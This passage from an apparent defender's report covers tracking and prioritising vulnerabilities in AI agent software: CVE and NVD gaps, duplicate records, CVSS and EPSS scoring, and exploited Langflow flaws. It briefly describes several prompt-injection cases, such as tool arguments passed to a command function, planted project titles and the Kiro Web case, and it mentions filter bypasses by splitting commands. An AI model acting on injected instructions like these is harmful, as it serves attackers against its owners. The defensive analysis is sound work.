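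An outside CNA can help adopters whose tools would otherwise find nothing, but it may know less about the product than the vendor does, and it has to work quickly. GCVE counted 8,186 records from VulnCheck in 180 days, about 45 a day. At that rate, it is not surprising that two advisories with the same text became two CVE records, though the duplicate text came from OpenClaw's maintainers.

Gooding describes a disagreement over whether the missing IDs mattered. Alexandre Dulaunoy of CIRCL asked why anyone needs a CVE ID when a documented, public GHSA already exists, and argued against depending on one central source. Josh Bressers of the security company Anchore agreed that the better security teams already use other identifiers, but said many organisations still ignore anything without a CVE ID. Bressers is right about present practice, but an adopter can still follow Dulaunoy's advice if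 its scanner reads GitHub's advisories or OSV.

CVE IDs can take weeks to appear. The BSI published a notice about several OpenClaw flaws at the start of April 2026 and first added CVE IDs two weeks later, according to the revision history in CIRCL's *OpenClaw* (2026). It added some IDs to another notice after a day and more after three weeks.

### The NVD's change of April 2026

Until 15 April 2026, NIST tried to analyse every CVE record. It analysed nearly 42,000 in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but submissions had grown by 263% since 2020. NIST now gives priority to CVEs that meet at least one of three conditions, which The Hacker News (2026) lists.

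- The flaw is in the KEV catalog.
- The US federal government uses the affected software.
- The affected software is "critical" under Executive Order 14028, a US order on cybersecurity from 2021.

Other CVEs still appear in the NVD, with the status "Not Scheduled". NIST's *Vulnerability Status* explains that NIST has no current plan to analyse such a record, either because it is outside the NVD's declared scope or because other work comes first. The status appears as "Deferred" in data that programs fetch from the NVD. NIST accepts that some of these flaws may seriously affect the systems that have them, so the status does not mean that a flaw is minor. Anyone can email NIST to request an analysis, but NIST promises to do the work only as resources allow.

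NIST also moved its backlog of unanalysed CVEs from before 1 March 2026 to "Not Scheduled". It no longer routinely adds a second score when the CNA has supplied one, and it re-analyses a record only when it learns of a change that materially affects the data it added. Coverage was already incomplete before April. VulnCheck estimated that NIST had analysed only about 32% of the CVEs with 2025 IDs, and that about 10,000 of that year's flaws had no CVSS score from anyone.

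Many agent packages probably fall outside the three conditions. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) lists operating systems, web browsers, login systems, backup software and network monitoring tools among the categories of critical software, but not agents. Open-source libraries count only when software in one of these categories contains them and needs them to work. But the order's general description covers software that runs with elevated privileges or controls access to data, which fits many agent platforms rather well. Federal agencies may also use the most popular frameworks, although outsiders can't easily find out which ones.

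The two OpenClaw timing records do not support this inference, because NIST analysed both even though OpenClaw is neither an operating system nor a browser. But they are a weak test, because the NVD received them on 5 March, when NIST still aimed to analyse every record. A fair sample would contain only records from after 15 April, such as GCVE's *CVE-2026-41404* (2026), another of VulnCheck's OpenClaw records, and would include smaller frameworks that no government is likely to use. Until someone checks such a sample, an adopter should look up the status of each record it depends on and not assume that NIST has analysed it.

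How much an adopter loses when NIST skips a record depends on what the CNA included in it. VulnCheck's two timing records already contained scores, a weakness type, a PURL and a CPE when they reached the NVD, so a scanner could have matched them without NIST. MITRE's record for the LiteLLM flaw has only "n/a" in the vendor and product fields, which gives a scanner almost nothing to match unless someone else adds the missing details. Tenable's *As the NVD scales back CVE enrichment* warns that the change is bad news for organisations whose scanning relies on the NVD's CPE names. An adopter choosing a scanner should ask where it gets its product names and what it does when the NVD has none.

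NIST's analysis never guaranteed quality either. One OpenClaw flaw had two IDs, and NIST's analysts scored it High under one and Low under the other. Neither score indicated that the records were duplicates.

Both US agencies involved are planning further changes. In August, NIST asked for advice on modernising the NVD for AI-assisted research (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*), and it accepted comments until 13 October. CISA has published a plan for more accurate CVE records and better data systems. O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, attributes the plan mainly to the number of new flaws and cites a forecast of 96,000 CVEs for 2026, which the actual total had passed by mid-November.

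### Frameworks split into several packages

A framework's name may cover several packages with separate version numbers. Developers who say they use "LangChain", for example, may have installed `langchain`, which contains the main features; `langchain-core`, which contains the basic components the other packages rely on; and `langchain-community`, a large collection of connections to other products. Each package has its own PURL, and a flaw in one doesn't necessarily affect the others.

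Suppose `langchain-core` has a flaw in every version before 1.4.2. (The flaw and the version numbers are invented.) A developer reads that LangChain has a serious vulnerability and uses pip, Python's standard installer, to upgrade `langchain`. The new `langchain` accepts any version of `langchain-core` from 1.3 up to, but not including, 2.0. The machine already has 1.3.5, which is within that range, so by default pip doesn't upgrade it. The developer now has the latest `langchain` but the same vulnerable `langchain-core`.

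| Package | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade | Vulnerable afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `langchain` | 1.3.0 | 1.5.0 | No |
| `langchain-core` | 1.3.5 | 1.3.5 | Yes |

After the upgrade, a scanner that reads every installed package will still raise an alert, but one that reads only the packages the developer asked for will not. A person who checks only the version of `langchain` will also miss the problem. The developer should upgrade `langchain-core` by name and then check its version in the running agent, because a container image built earlier may still hold the old package.

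A vague record can cause the opposite error. If it lists the product only as "LangChain" and the safe version as 1.4.2, a scanner may compare that number with the version of `langchain` and report the agent as safe.

A flaw in a platform's plugin can be recorded under the plugin's name. The *OpenClaw CVE & Security Advisory Tracker* lists CVE-2026-28474, a critical flaw in OpenClaw's plugin for the chat service Nextcloud Talk. The record gives the product as "nextcloud-talk", not OpenClaw, so someone checking an inventory that lists only the platform could miss it.

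### A tracking routine

An adopter can follow most of these records with free tools and modest regular work. The routine below assumes a small organisation with a few agents, some self-hosted and some run by vendors.

1. Make an inventory of each agent from the system as it actually runs. It should list the platform, frameworks, plugins, MCP servers and outside model services, with exact versions and a PURL for each package. An SBOM generator can produce most of this. Someone should add former product names by hand, along with the accounts and tokens the agent can use.

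2. Subscribe to the security advisories and release notes of every open-source project in the inventory. Add a scanner that reads GitHub's reviewed advisories or OSV, a feed of CVE records and the KEV catalog. The project's own page matters most for new platforms, since it may list advisories that GitHub's central database does not yet contain.

3. Run the scanner every day and after every release, and match by PURL wherever possible. About once a week, search for current and former product names as well, to catch records with a missing or outdated PURL. Include changed records in the search. VulnCheck updated its part of GCVE's *CVE-2026-32064* (2026), another OpenClaw record, as recently as 8 October.

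4. Merge duplicates. Entries that list each other as aliases usually belong together. If two entries have no such link, compare their descriptions and the code changes that fixed them. The same code change is not enough by itself, because a developer can repair two different flaws at once. Keep every ID in the merged entry so that a later alert leads back to it.

5. Check whether the agent uses the vulnerable feature and whether an attacker could reach it. If the sources disagree about the first safe version, install the later one.

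6. Give each entry to a named person with a deadline, and have that person confirm the fix on the running system. If the organisation decides not to upgrade, record the reason and a date for looking at it again.

The entry for OpenClaw's timing flaw might look like this for an adopter with version 2026.2.6.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| IDs | CVE-2026-28464, CVE-2026-28475 and both GHSA IDs |
| Package | `pkg:npm/openclaw`, formerly `pkg:npm/clawdbot` |
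| Needed for an attack | Network access to the hooks |
| Until the upgrade | Block outside access to the hooks |
| Upgrade to | 2026.2.13 or later |
| After the upgrade | Replace the hook token, and search the configuration file for exposed keys |
| Owner | The engineer who runs the agent server |

Flaws without a CVE ID should go into the same list under their GHSA ID. If a flaw has no public identifier, the adopter can assign an internal number and save a copy of the vendor's notice or the code change. An internal number also works for a report the vendor rejected, such as the ones about MCP's local servers, if the adopter thinks its setup is exposed. An adopter whose tools or auditors recognise only CVE IDs can ask the vendor or a suitable CNA to assign one, but should upgrade without waiting for it.

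Hosted services need a different kind of entry because there is usually no package to scan or version to compare. The adopter should record what data the service holds, which accounts it can reach, how to disconnect it and where the vendor publishes security notices. Since vendors may fix hosted flaws without announcing them, it is worth asking the vendor to commit in the contract to reporting any flaw that may have exposed the customer's data or damaged its logs. When a notice arrives, the owner should first find out which dates it covers, and can then search the adopter's logs for that period and replace any credentials the service could have leaked.

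## Kinds of flaw, severity scores and exploitation

An adopter that tracks every flaw in its agents will soon have more than it can deal with at once. A sensible order for handling them depends on severity scores, what kind of mistake each flaw is, what the agent can reach, and whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. Adopters usually start with the highest severity scores, but two databases can score the same flaw quite differently, and attackers never use most of the high-scoring flaws.

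### Familiar mistakes with a model in the middle

Shifat and colleagues studied whether language models had introduced new kinds of programming mistake. They found their 295 advisories by searching GitHub's database for words such as "llm", "langchain" and "mcp". They then reviewed all 133 affected packages by hand and excluded 33 that had little to do with language models. This left 260 advisories, from which they drew a random sample of 100.

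Two of the researchers independently labelled the sample with categories from the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of risks from a non-profit that publishes software security guidance. An advisory could have several labels. The two researchers agreed well, scoring 0.76 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| OWASP category | Meaning | Advisories out of 100 |
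|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | A compromised or unsafe model, dataset, tool or dependency | 44 |
| Excessive agency | The model has more permissions or autonomy than it needs | 20 |
| Prompt injection | Input makes the model behave in unintended ways | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | The system exposes private data | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption | Someone can use up computing power or money | 17 |
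| Improper output handling | Software uses the model's output without checking it | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | Someone tampers with training or stored data | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the way the system stores text for retrieval | 1 |

Shifat and colleagues found no new type of mistake at the level of code. In the full set, code injection appeared 24 times, and command injection and unsafe deserialisation 22 times each. Their method was unlikely to reveal a new type, because whoever fills in an advisory has to choose from the existing CWE catalogue and will tend to pick the nearest familiar entry. But individual cases, such as Microsoft's hotel-finding agent, also suggest that the underlying mistakes are old ones.

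The way attackers reach the mistake is newer. In one advisory, GHSA-3ch2-jxxc-v4xf, an attacker's text influenced the values the model passed to a tool, and the program passed them unchecked to a function that ran commands. Seven of the 100 advisories involved this combination of prompt injection, improper output handling and excessive agency. The supply chain label is less informative because it could apply to nearly any flaw in a package that other people build on. Advisories with this label involved flaws ranging from missing logins to database injection.

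A much larger study also found mostly conventional flaws. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) used AI agents to classify about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025, with some agents criticising the classifications others proposed. About 1.57% of the records concerned AI. Two thirds of these described traditional flaws in the software that AI systems depend on, and one third had implications for attacks on AI itself. The true split may be different because short CVE descriptions often leave out the model's part in an attack. Maugeri recommends using the full advisories as well in future work.

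Prompt injection is rarer still in OpenClaw's records. In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) sorted 470 advisories from 31 January to 15 April 2026 by the part of the platform at fault. Only 11 concerned the text that the model receives.

These small numbers may understate the problem of prompt injection, because all three studies counted published records and many reports about model behaviour never become records. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that only 64% had a channel for reporting flaws and 18% explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities. Vendors excluded problems with AI features more often than any other kind, in 50% of cases.

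### Who may give an agent orders

Costa's *It's Not Just XSS Anymore* analysed all 1,352 advisories that GitHub reviewed from January to June 2026 for PyPI, the main registry of Python packages. AI tools accounted for 347 of them. About a third of the flaws in AI tools concerned access control. For example, some functions could be used by anyone without logging in, and others let one user open another's data by changing an identifier. Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run code in a visitor's browser, was more common in ordinary web applications.

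Costa works for Safety, a company that sells a vulnerability database, and the article ends by promoting it. But the underlying advisories are public, so others can check the counts.

Costa emphasizes access control and Shifat and colleagues emphasize injection, but their figures differ less than this suggests. Code injection made up about 8% of the flaws in both datasets. Shifat and colleagues grouped several kinds of injection together, while Costa grouped several kinds of access control flaws. The datasets also covered different software. Costa's most-affected package, with 78 advisories, was Open WebUI, a web interface for language models. An application with many user accounts needs many permission checks, and developers can make mistakes in any of them.

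OpenClaw had similar trouble. Its gateway, which passes requests between the other parts, and its connections to chat services together accounted for just over half of the 470 advisories. In Nextcloud Talk, for example, each user has a permanent ID and a display name that they can change. An OpenClaw owner could restrict the agent to a user called "alice", but OpenClaw accepted a match with either the ID or the display name. Anyone on the same Nextcloud server could therefore rename themselves "alice" and give the agent orders. The developers had made the same mistake with Telegram usernames, and had written an automated test to confirm that matching by username worked. After the fix, they reversed the test to confirm that OpenClaw blocks messages that match only by username.

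An attacker who does this needs no prompt injection, because the agent is following instructions from someone it has wrongly accepted as its owner.

### Counts, definitions and scrutiny

Estimates of the number of AI vulnerabilities vary widely. Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025) found 13 in the part of the year it covered. Black Kite's *The AI Factor* cites a count by the security company Trend Micro of more than 2,100 for the whole year, or 4.42% of all CVEs. The counts differ mostly because their definitions differ. Fluency Security counted only flaws in AI frameworks and their implementations, not secondary tools. A broad definition also includes all the ordinary software around a model, where most of the recorded flaws are.

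Even for a single product, the number of advisories depends on who has been looking for flaws. For OpenClaw, a coordinated audit produced the first 73 advisories by 16 February. Another 150 followed in the second half of that month, while the developers were still merging fixes for the first group. The ranking of the most affected parts also changed.

| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories by February | Advisories by mid-April |
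|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 40 | 121 |
| Connections to chat services | 35 | 119 |
| Command filter | 46 | 77 |
| Tool calls | 40 | 69 |
| Container sandbox | 17 | 39 |
| Plugins and skills | 7 | 28 |
| Text the model receives | 5 | 11 |
| Other | 0 | 6 |

In February the command filter looked like the weakest part. By April it ranked third, although researchers had found 31 more flaws in it. Suwansathit and colleagues trace many of these flaws to one assumption, that the filter could tell from a command's text which program the command would run. Attackers kept finding ways to make a forbidden command look permitted, such as splitting it across lines or abbreviating an option. A redesign might have removed all these bypasses at once, but each one added to the total number of flaws.

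The agent framework PraisonAI shows the effect of scrutiny even more clearly. Its packages had 120 advisories in the first half of 2026, more than any other project in Costa's data, and 38 of them appeared on 18 June. Many use the same style to trace an attacker's input line by line to the dangerous function, which suggests a systematic audit. All 120 advisories list a fixed version. A rival framework with three advisories might be better built or might never have been inspected.

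Severity, like the number of advisories, varies widely between packages. None of the 26 advisories for the PDF library pypdf were High or Critical, compared with 83% of PraisonAI's. Across all AI tools, 71% of advisories were High or Critical, compared with 45% for all other packages. PraisonAI explains only part of this difference, because about 65% of AI advisories are still High or Critical when its own are excluded. That is roughly the same share as among the advisories Shifat and colleagues collected.

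Even without PraisonAI, the monthly number of AI advisories rose from 16 in January to 47 in June, across 20 projects. People are finding and publishing more flaws, but it is unclear from these figures whether the software is getting worse, since more people were searching with better tools.

Safety's commercial interest matters most for the advisories without a CVE ID, which its database covers. Costa counted 167 of these, or 12% of the total. They made up 20% of the advisories for AI tools and 10% of the rest. An adopter relying only on CVE IDs would have missed the AI advisories without one, but a scanner that reads GitHub's free database would have found them all. A few projects that publish many advisories without requesting IDs could account for much of the difference, as OpenClaw did among JavaScript packages.

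### A weakness type for prompt injection

The CWE catalogue has had an entry for prompt injection since 2024, when Max Rattray of Praetorian submitted it. The entry, CWE-1427, covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to tell users' input from the developer's instructions. The catalogue classifies it as a kind of command injection. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists only 32 CVE records that cite CWE-1427, while the CVE catalogue now grows by more than 100,000 records a year.

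The boundaries of CWE-1427 are unclear. According to its description, any outside source, even Wikipedia, may contain malicious text. But under its guidance for labelling flaws, a different CWE may be more suitable for jailbreaks, which persuade a model to ignore its safety rules, and for prompts built from third-party sources that the product should not have trusted. Indirect prompt injection often works through such sources. CNAs label these flaws inconsistently. In Vikunja, a task manager, a project member could put instructions in a project's title, and another member's coding agent would load them as authoritative. VulnCheck assigned this flaw only CWE-1427. For a similar flaw in the coding agent DeepSeek-Reasonix, another CNA assigned both CWE-1427 and CWE-349, which covers software that accepts untrusted data along with trusted data.

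CWE-1427 also doesn't indicate what the attacker gained. One of the 32 records describes a monitoring product whose chat assistant could reveal its hidden instructions to a logged-in user. Another describes Kiro Web, Amazon's hosted coding environment, where crafted text could run commands in a customer's workspace if the agent repeated it. An adopter would want to treat these two flaws very differently. The Kiro record adds CWE-78, for command injection, which is much more helpful. It also lists models the attack worked with, such as DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, so the choice of model affected whether customers were exposed, even though the fault was in Amazon's software.

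The CWE-1427 label is also sometimes wrong. In December 2026, IBM used it for a flaw in its IBM i operating system that involves no language model. Counting prompt injections by searching for CWE-1427 will therefore include this flaw and miss most actual prompt injections.

### Calculating a severity score

CVE-2026-28453 is a conventional flaw in OpenClaw. Versions before 2026.2.14 did not check the file paths inside TAR archives, a common format for bundling files. An attacker could create an archive that placed files outside the intended folder when OpenClaw unpacked it, and could use this to change settings or plant code.

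GCVE's *CVE-2026-28453* (2026) includes VulnCheck's judgements under CVSS version 3.1. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document*, from FIRST, the non-profit that maintains CVSS, assigns a fixed number to each judgement.

| Input | VulnCheck's judgement | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | None | 0.85 |
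| User interaction | None | 0.85 |
| Scope | Unchanged | Selects the formula |
| Confidentiality | High | 0.56 |
| Integrity | None | 0 |
| Availability | None | 0 |

The calculation takes four steps.

1. Combine the three kinds of harm: 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0) = 0.56.
2. Multiply by 6.42 to get the impact: 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595.
3. Work out how easy the attack is: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887.
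4. Add the two results and round up to one decimal place: 3.595 + 3.887 = 7.482, which becomes 7.5, or High.

Scope is "changed" when an attack on one component harms another that a different security authority controls, such as when code escapes a sandbox and reaches the host. The formula then gives a higher score. The impact is 7.52 × (0.56 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.56 − 0.02)¹⁵, or 3.993. Adding the exploitability score of 3.887 and multiplying the sum by 1.08 gives 8.510, which rounds up to 8.6.

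The group behind CVSS fitted the formula's odd constants to expert judgments of severity, not to measurements of damage. Using real vulnerabilities, it sorted combinations of inputs into severity levels, then adjusted the formula until its scores roughly matched those levels. It accepted errors of up to half a point, so a combination that the experts considered High can score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3, and a difference of a few tenths between two flaws means very little.

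The inputs matter more, and VulnCheck's look wrong, because the score of 7.5 was calculated with no harm to integrity even though the flaw lets an attacker write files. The record also contains a CVSS 4.0 score, for which VulnCheck rated the harm to integrity as High. OSV's *GHSA-p25h-9q54-ffvw* (2026) republishes GitHub's advisory, which has another score.

| Source of the score | CVSS version | Score | Does a user have to act? | Integrity | Availability |
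|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | 3.1 | 7.5, High | No | None | None |
| GitHub's advisory | 3.1 | 8.1, High | Yes | High | None |
| NIST | 3.1 | 9.8, Critical | No | High | High |
| VulnCheck and GitHub's advisory | 4.0 | 8.3, High | Yes | High | None |

Some of this disagreement is hard to avoid with agents, because the same flaw could be exploited with or without user interaction. FIRST defines user interaction as action by a person other than the attacker. The owner takes part if OpenClaw unpacks the archive because they asked it to install something, but not if an injected instruction makes the agent download and unpack the archive by itself.

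Attack complexity raises a similar problem when an attack depends on the model. FIRST reserves "Low" for attacks that an attacker can expect to repeat successfully. An injection that works one time in five hardly fits that description, but an attacker who can send the same email 20 times will probably succeed anyway. Changing only this input to "High" in VulnCheck's calculation lowers the score from 7.5 to 5.9, which is rated Medium.

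### Credentials for other systems

An agent often holds credentials for systems far more valuable than the agent itself. CVSS can only partly account for this.

If an attacker uses a flaw in an agent to read its owner's mail, the scope has changed, because the mail provider decides who may open that mailbox and is therefore a separate security authority. If the attacker only copies the agent's mail token and logs in an hour later, the scope is less clear. FIRST tells analysts to score the outcome "most directly and predictably associated with the attack", and gives a stolen administrator password as an example of high harm to confidentiality. An analyst could reasonably stop at the theft and leave the scope unchanged. With VulnCheck's other inputs, a flaw scores 8.6 if the scope changes and 7.5 if it does not, although the attacker reads the same mail in both cases.

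Changed scope also adds the same amount whatever the agent can reach. The published score is the same whether the agent holds a token for a shared lunch calendar or a key to the payroll system. The person who calculates the score can do little about this, because each adopter chooses which accounts to connect. Version 4.0 has separate fields for harm to other systems, but in the OpenClaw record VulnCheck set all of them to "none".

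FIRST says the published figure is only a base score, which adopters should adjust to their own circumstances. For instance, they can rate how much confidentiality matters on the affected system. VulnCheck's score of 7.5 for the OpenClaw flaw falls to 5.7 with a low rating and rises to 9.3 with a high one. If the adopter also decides that the scope has changed, the high rating gives the maximum of 10. These adjustments account for the payroll key fairly well, but only if someone knows that the agent holds it, which is another reason to list accounts and tokens in the inventory. Kathleen Moriarty argues in a RIPE Labs article that a static base score is becoming less informative for adopters because it ignores protections in the environment where the code runs. An isolated agent with a test account may deserve a much lower score than the published one.

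### One LangChain flaw, two severity ratings

Scope alone explains a well-known disagreement over LangChain. Programs often serialise objects, converting them to text for storage, and later rebuild them from that text. LangChain marks its own serialised objects with the key "lc". According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), two of its functions did not neutralise this key when it appeared in ordinary data. An attacker who could get such data into an application could make LangChain rebuild it as a trusted object. LangChain fixed the flaw in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5.

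Red Hat's *CVE-2025-68664* lists two severity scores for the flaw, 9.3 from Red Hat and 8.2 from the NVD. Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) lists the inputs behind both scores. They differ only in scope, which Red Hat considers changed, and this difference raises the rating from High to Critical.

Both ratings are defensible. The library runs inside the application with the same permissions, which supports unchanged scope. But Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* describes attackers using prompt injection and LangChain flaws to steal secrets, which may give access to other systems and so support changed scope. Red Hat explains that scores for open-source components can differ because vendors ship different versions and build them differently, but this does not obviously explain a disagreement about scope. Red Hat also states that attackers could run any code, while its score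 assumes only low harm to integrity and none to availability. If that description is right, even 9.3 is too low.

Frameworks are especially hard to score because they do nothing until a developer builds something with them. In *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities*, INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, advises analysts to assume a library is used in the worst reasonable way and to state their assumptions where possible. They may also publish several base scores for one flaw. A flaw that scores 9.3 may therefore pose little risk to an application that never rebuilds stored data from outsiders.

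### Proposals for AI-specific scores

Some researchers would rather change the scoring system. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) proposes dynamic scoring, in which a score changes over time, and the addition of kinds of harm specific to AI. OWASP has been developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System on a related principle. It supplements a CVSS score with an assessment of traits such as an agent's autonomy and access to tools.

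Such a score could distinguish between an archive flaw in a simple file viewer and the same flaw in an agent that acts unsupervised with access to a dozen accounts. The idea faces two serious objections. First, autonomy and tool access depend largely on how the adopter has set up the agent, so a vendor or database cannot publish one score that suits every adopter, and adopters calculating their own could use the adjustments that CVSS already offers. Second, extra inputs would create more room for disagreement. Three organisations disagreed on whether the OpenClaw archive flaw needed a user's help or harmed integrity, and both questions are much easier to answer than how autonomous an agent is.

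A new severity score would be more convincing if its supporters showed that independent analysts scored the same flaws similarly, and that the scores predicted damage better than CVSS does. Until then, an adopter will probably learn more from listing what the agent can access.

### Severity, likelihood and risk

Severity is how bad an attack would be if it succeeded. Likelihood is the chance that someone will attempt it and succeed. Risk combines the two for a particular adopter, and depends on whether an attacker can reach the flaw and what the adopter would lose. CVSS base scores measure only severity.

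The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given CVE anywhere within the next 30 days. On 13 November 2026, the estimate for the OpenClaw archive flaw was 0.476%, or about 1 in 210.

An EPSS figure is a forecast for the whole internet, so it cannot show whether a particular agent is exposed. The figure can also change greatly over time. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2025-68664* recorded an early figure of almost zero for the LangChain flaw, but by August 2026 Expel listed it at 41.45%. An adopter that checked only the early figure would have put the flaw at the bottom of its list. Flaws without a CVE ID have no EPSS figure, which excludes a fifth of the AI advisories that Costa counted.

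Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces a decision instead of a severity score. An organisation answers a few questions about a flaw, and the combination of answers determines whether it should keep the flaw under observation, repair it sooner than usual or act immediately. CISA publishes its answers to three of the questions for many CVEs.

- **Exploitation:** is there no known exploit, a public demonstration, or an active attack?
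- **Automatable:** could an attacker automate the attack against many targets?
- **Technical impact:** would the attacker gain partial or total control of the vulnerable component?

The organisation has to decide how important the affected system is to its work and to the public. CISA's answers for the OpenClaw flaw were "none", "no" and "partial". They date from 9 March 2026, so an adopter should check whether anything has changed since.

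The archive flaw, which NIST scores at 9.8, ranks near the top of a list sorted by NIST's scores but slightly below the middle of one sorted by EPSS. The lower position is about right for an adopter that runs OpenClaw on a spare machine with a test account and opens only its own archives. An adopter that lets OpenClaw read company mail and install plugins published by strangers has good reason to upgrade straight away, because it has given attackers both a way in and something worth stealing.

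### Flaws that attackers have used

The best-documented attacks on agent software target Langflow, a visual agent builder. In August 2026, the security company Expel compiled the AI-related entries in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, and six of the 11 are Langflow flaws.

| Date CISA listed it | CVE ID | Mistake | First safe version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 May 2025 | CVE-2025-3248 | Anyone could run code without logging in | 1.3.0 |
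| 25 March 2026 | CVE-2026-33017 | Anyone could run code without logging in | 1.9.0 |
| 21 May 2026 | CVE-2025-34291 | Langflow trusted requests from any website its user visited | 1.7.0 |
| 7 July 2026 | CVE-2026-55255 | A logged-in user could run someone else's workflow | 1.9.2 |
| 21 July 2026 | CVE-2026-0770 | Anyone could run code without logging in | 1.3.0 or 1.9.0 |
| 5 August 2026 | CVE-2026-9198 | An attacker could run code remotely | 1.10.1 |

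The dates show when CISA confirmed exploitation, but the attacks began earlier. CVE-2025-34291 has an ID from 2025 but entered the catalog in May 2026, after a newer flaw. For CVE-2026-0770, Expel gives 1.3.0 as the safe version but links to the 1.9.0 release, so the later version is the safer choice. CVE-2026-5027, another Langflow flaw, is not in Expel's table, so its exploitation is unconfirmed but not ruled out.

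An adopter that installed version 1.9.0 in March would have needed two more upgrades by early August. Keeping the server off the public internet would have given longer-lasting protection against most of these attacks, which Expel traces to functions that ran code or workflows without checking who sent the request. None of Expel's descriptions of the Langflow flaws involves prompt injection. Attackers did not need to trick a model when they could send commands straight to the server, although attacks through a model are also harder to notice and less likely to have a CVE ID.

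Of the other five entries, two are flaws in LiteLLM and one each is in Ray and MLflow, which developers use to run and manage AI models. The fifth is a flaw in the security scanner Trivy. Expel lists it among LiteLLM's risks because it involved malicious code in the supply chain.

The 11 entries are less than 1% of the more than 1,250 CVEs that Expel was tracking in products from 50 AI vendors. The true share of exploited flaws is higher by an unknown amount, because the catalog misses attacks that nobody detected or reported. Expel's headline figure of 4.2% is not a measured rate of exploitation, because its analysts chose which CVEs to count. They picked the three riskiest for each of nine products and six for Langflow, then divided these 33 by the roughly 770 CVEs recorded for all ten products. They also accepted published attack code and high EPSS scores as evidence, though neither shows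 that an attack took place.

Confirmed exploitation should outweigh the other measures. When Expel published its table, CVE-2026-9198 had an EPSS score of only 17.35%, although CISA had already listed it as exploited. A poorly documented flaw can also be dangerous. Costa checked 261 advisories for the most-affected AI packages and found only five with no fixed version, no link to the code change and no vendor notice. One of the five was CVE-2026-0770, which attackers later used against Langflow servers.

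## What a vendor's security documentation should contain

To adjust a published severity score to its own circumstances, an adopter needs to know which tools an agent has, who may give the agent orders and where the agent keeps its credentials. Most of this information has to come from the vendor, who usually spreads it over several documents. Open-source projects typically have a SECURITY.md file, which explains how to report a flaw and what the maintainers count as one. The manual covers settings, and the release notes cover changes. Some large AI companies also publish a system card, a report on how they tested a model or product.

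OpenClaw, the self-hosted platform with hundreds of advisories, is a good example because its maintainers explain their security decisions in more detail than most vendors do, and they revised several of those decisions during 2026.

### Legal duties and voluntary standards

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will make part of this documentation compulsory for manufacturers from 11 December 2027. Annex II lists the information that must accompany a product. Annex VII lists the contents of a technical file, which the manufacturer has to show to regulators but not to customers. Adopters therefore have no right under the Act to see the file's risk assessment or test reports, but they can ask for them in a contract.

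Four other documents are voluntary. RFC 9116 is an internet specification for publishing a security contact. ISO/IEC 29147 is an international standard on vulnerability disclosure. ETSI EN 304 223 is a European standard for the security of AI models and systems. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a baseline for open-source projects, with three levels of increasing strictness. All four use words such as "must" or "shall", but these requirements bind only vendors that choose to follow the document or have promised a customer that they will.

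| Subject | Duty under the Act | Voluntary documents that cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a flaw | Give a contact point and say where the disclosure policy is | All four |
| Length of support | State when security support ends | OpenSSF |
| Purpose and trust | Describe the intended purpose, the security properties, and foreseeable uses or misuses that create significant risks | ETSI, OpenSSF |
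| Set-up, updates and removal | Give instructions for each | ETSI |
| Components | Draw up an SBOM; giving it to users is optional | OpenSSF |
| Fixed flaws | Publish a description once an update is available | ISO/IEC 29147, OpenSSF |
| Test results | Keep reports in the technical file | ETSI |

None of these documents requires a vendor to publish how often prompt injection succeeds against its agent.

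### Reporting, support and updates

A reporting policy should give a private address for reports and state how soon the vendor will acknowledge a report and decide whether it is valid, and when it aims to release a fix. It should also set a date after which the finder may publish. A policy that offers only a general contact form and an assurance that the vendor takes security seriously is poor. RFC 9116 makes the reporting address easy to find by specifying a text file that sits at the same location on every website and includes an expiry date, after which readers should not rely on it. The response times help an adopter estimate how long it might have to run an agent with a known flaw.

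OpenClaw's maintainers give an email address for reports, and their *SECURITY.md* lists eight things a report must contain. Reports without reproduction steps, a demonstrated impact and advice on a fix get lower priority. *Incident response* explains how the maintainers rate severity and commits them to acknowledging reports, but it sets no response times. For the most serious flaws, they promise to prepare a patch "as fast as practical". Volunteers with no security budget may be right not to promise more. But the maintainers also ask finders not to publish anything until there is a fix, so a finder who complied could wait indefinitely. GitHub's guide is fairer to finders because it accepts publication when maintainers do not respond.

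The vendor should also list the versions that receive security fixes, with an end date for each. Adopters use this list to decide which version to install and when they will have to replace it. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the support period must be at least five years unless people are likely to use the product for less time. "We support the latest version" is not enough if the vendor releases several versions a month and some of them change how the agent behaves. OpenClaw's policy gives the oldest acceptable version of Node.js, the software OpenClaw runs on, but not the supported versions of OpenClaw itself. OpenClaw's incident process refers to "supported releases" without listing them.

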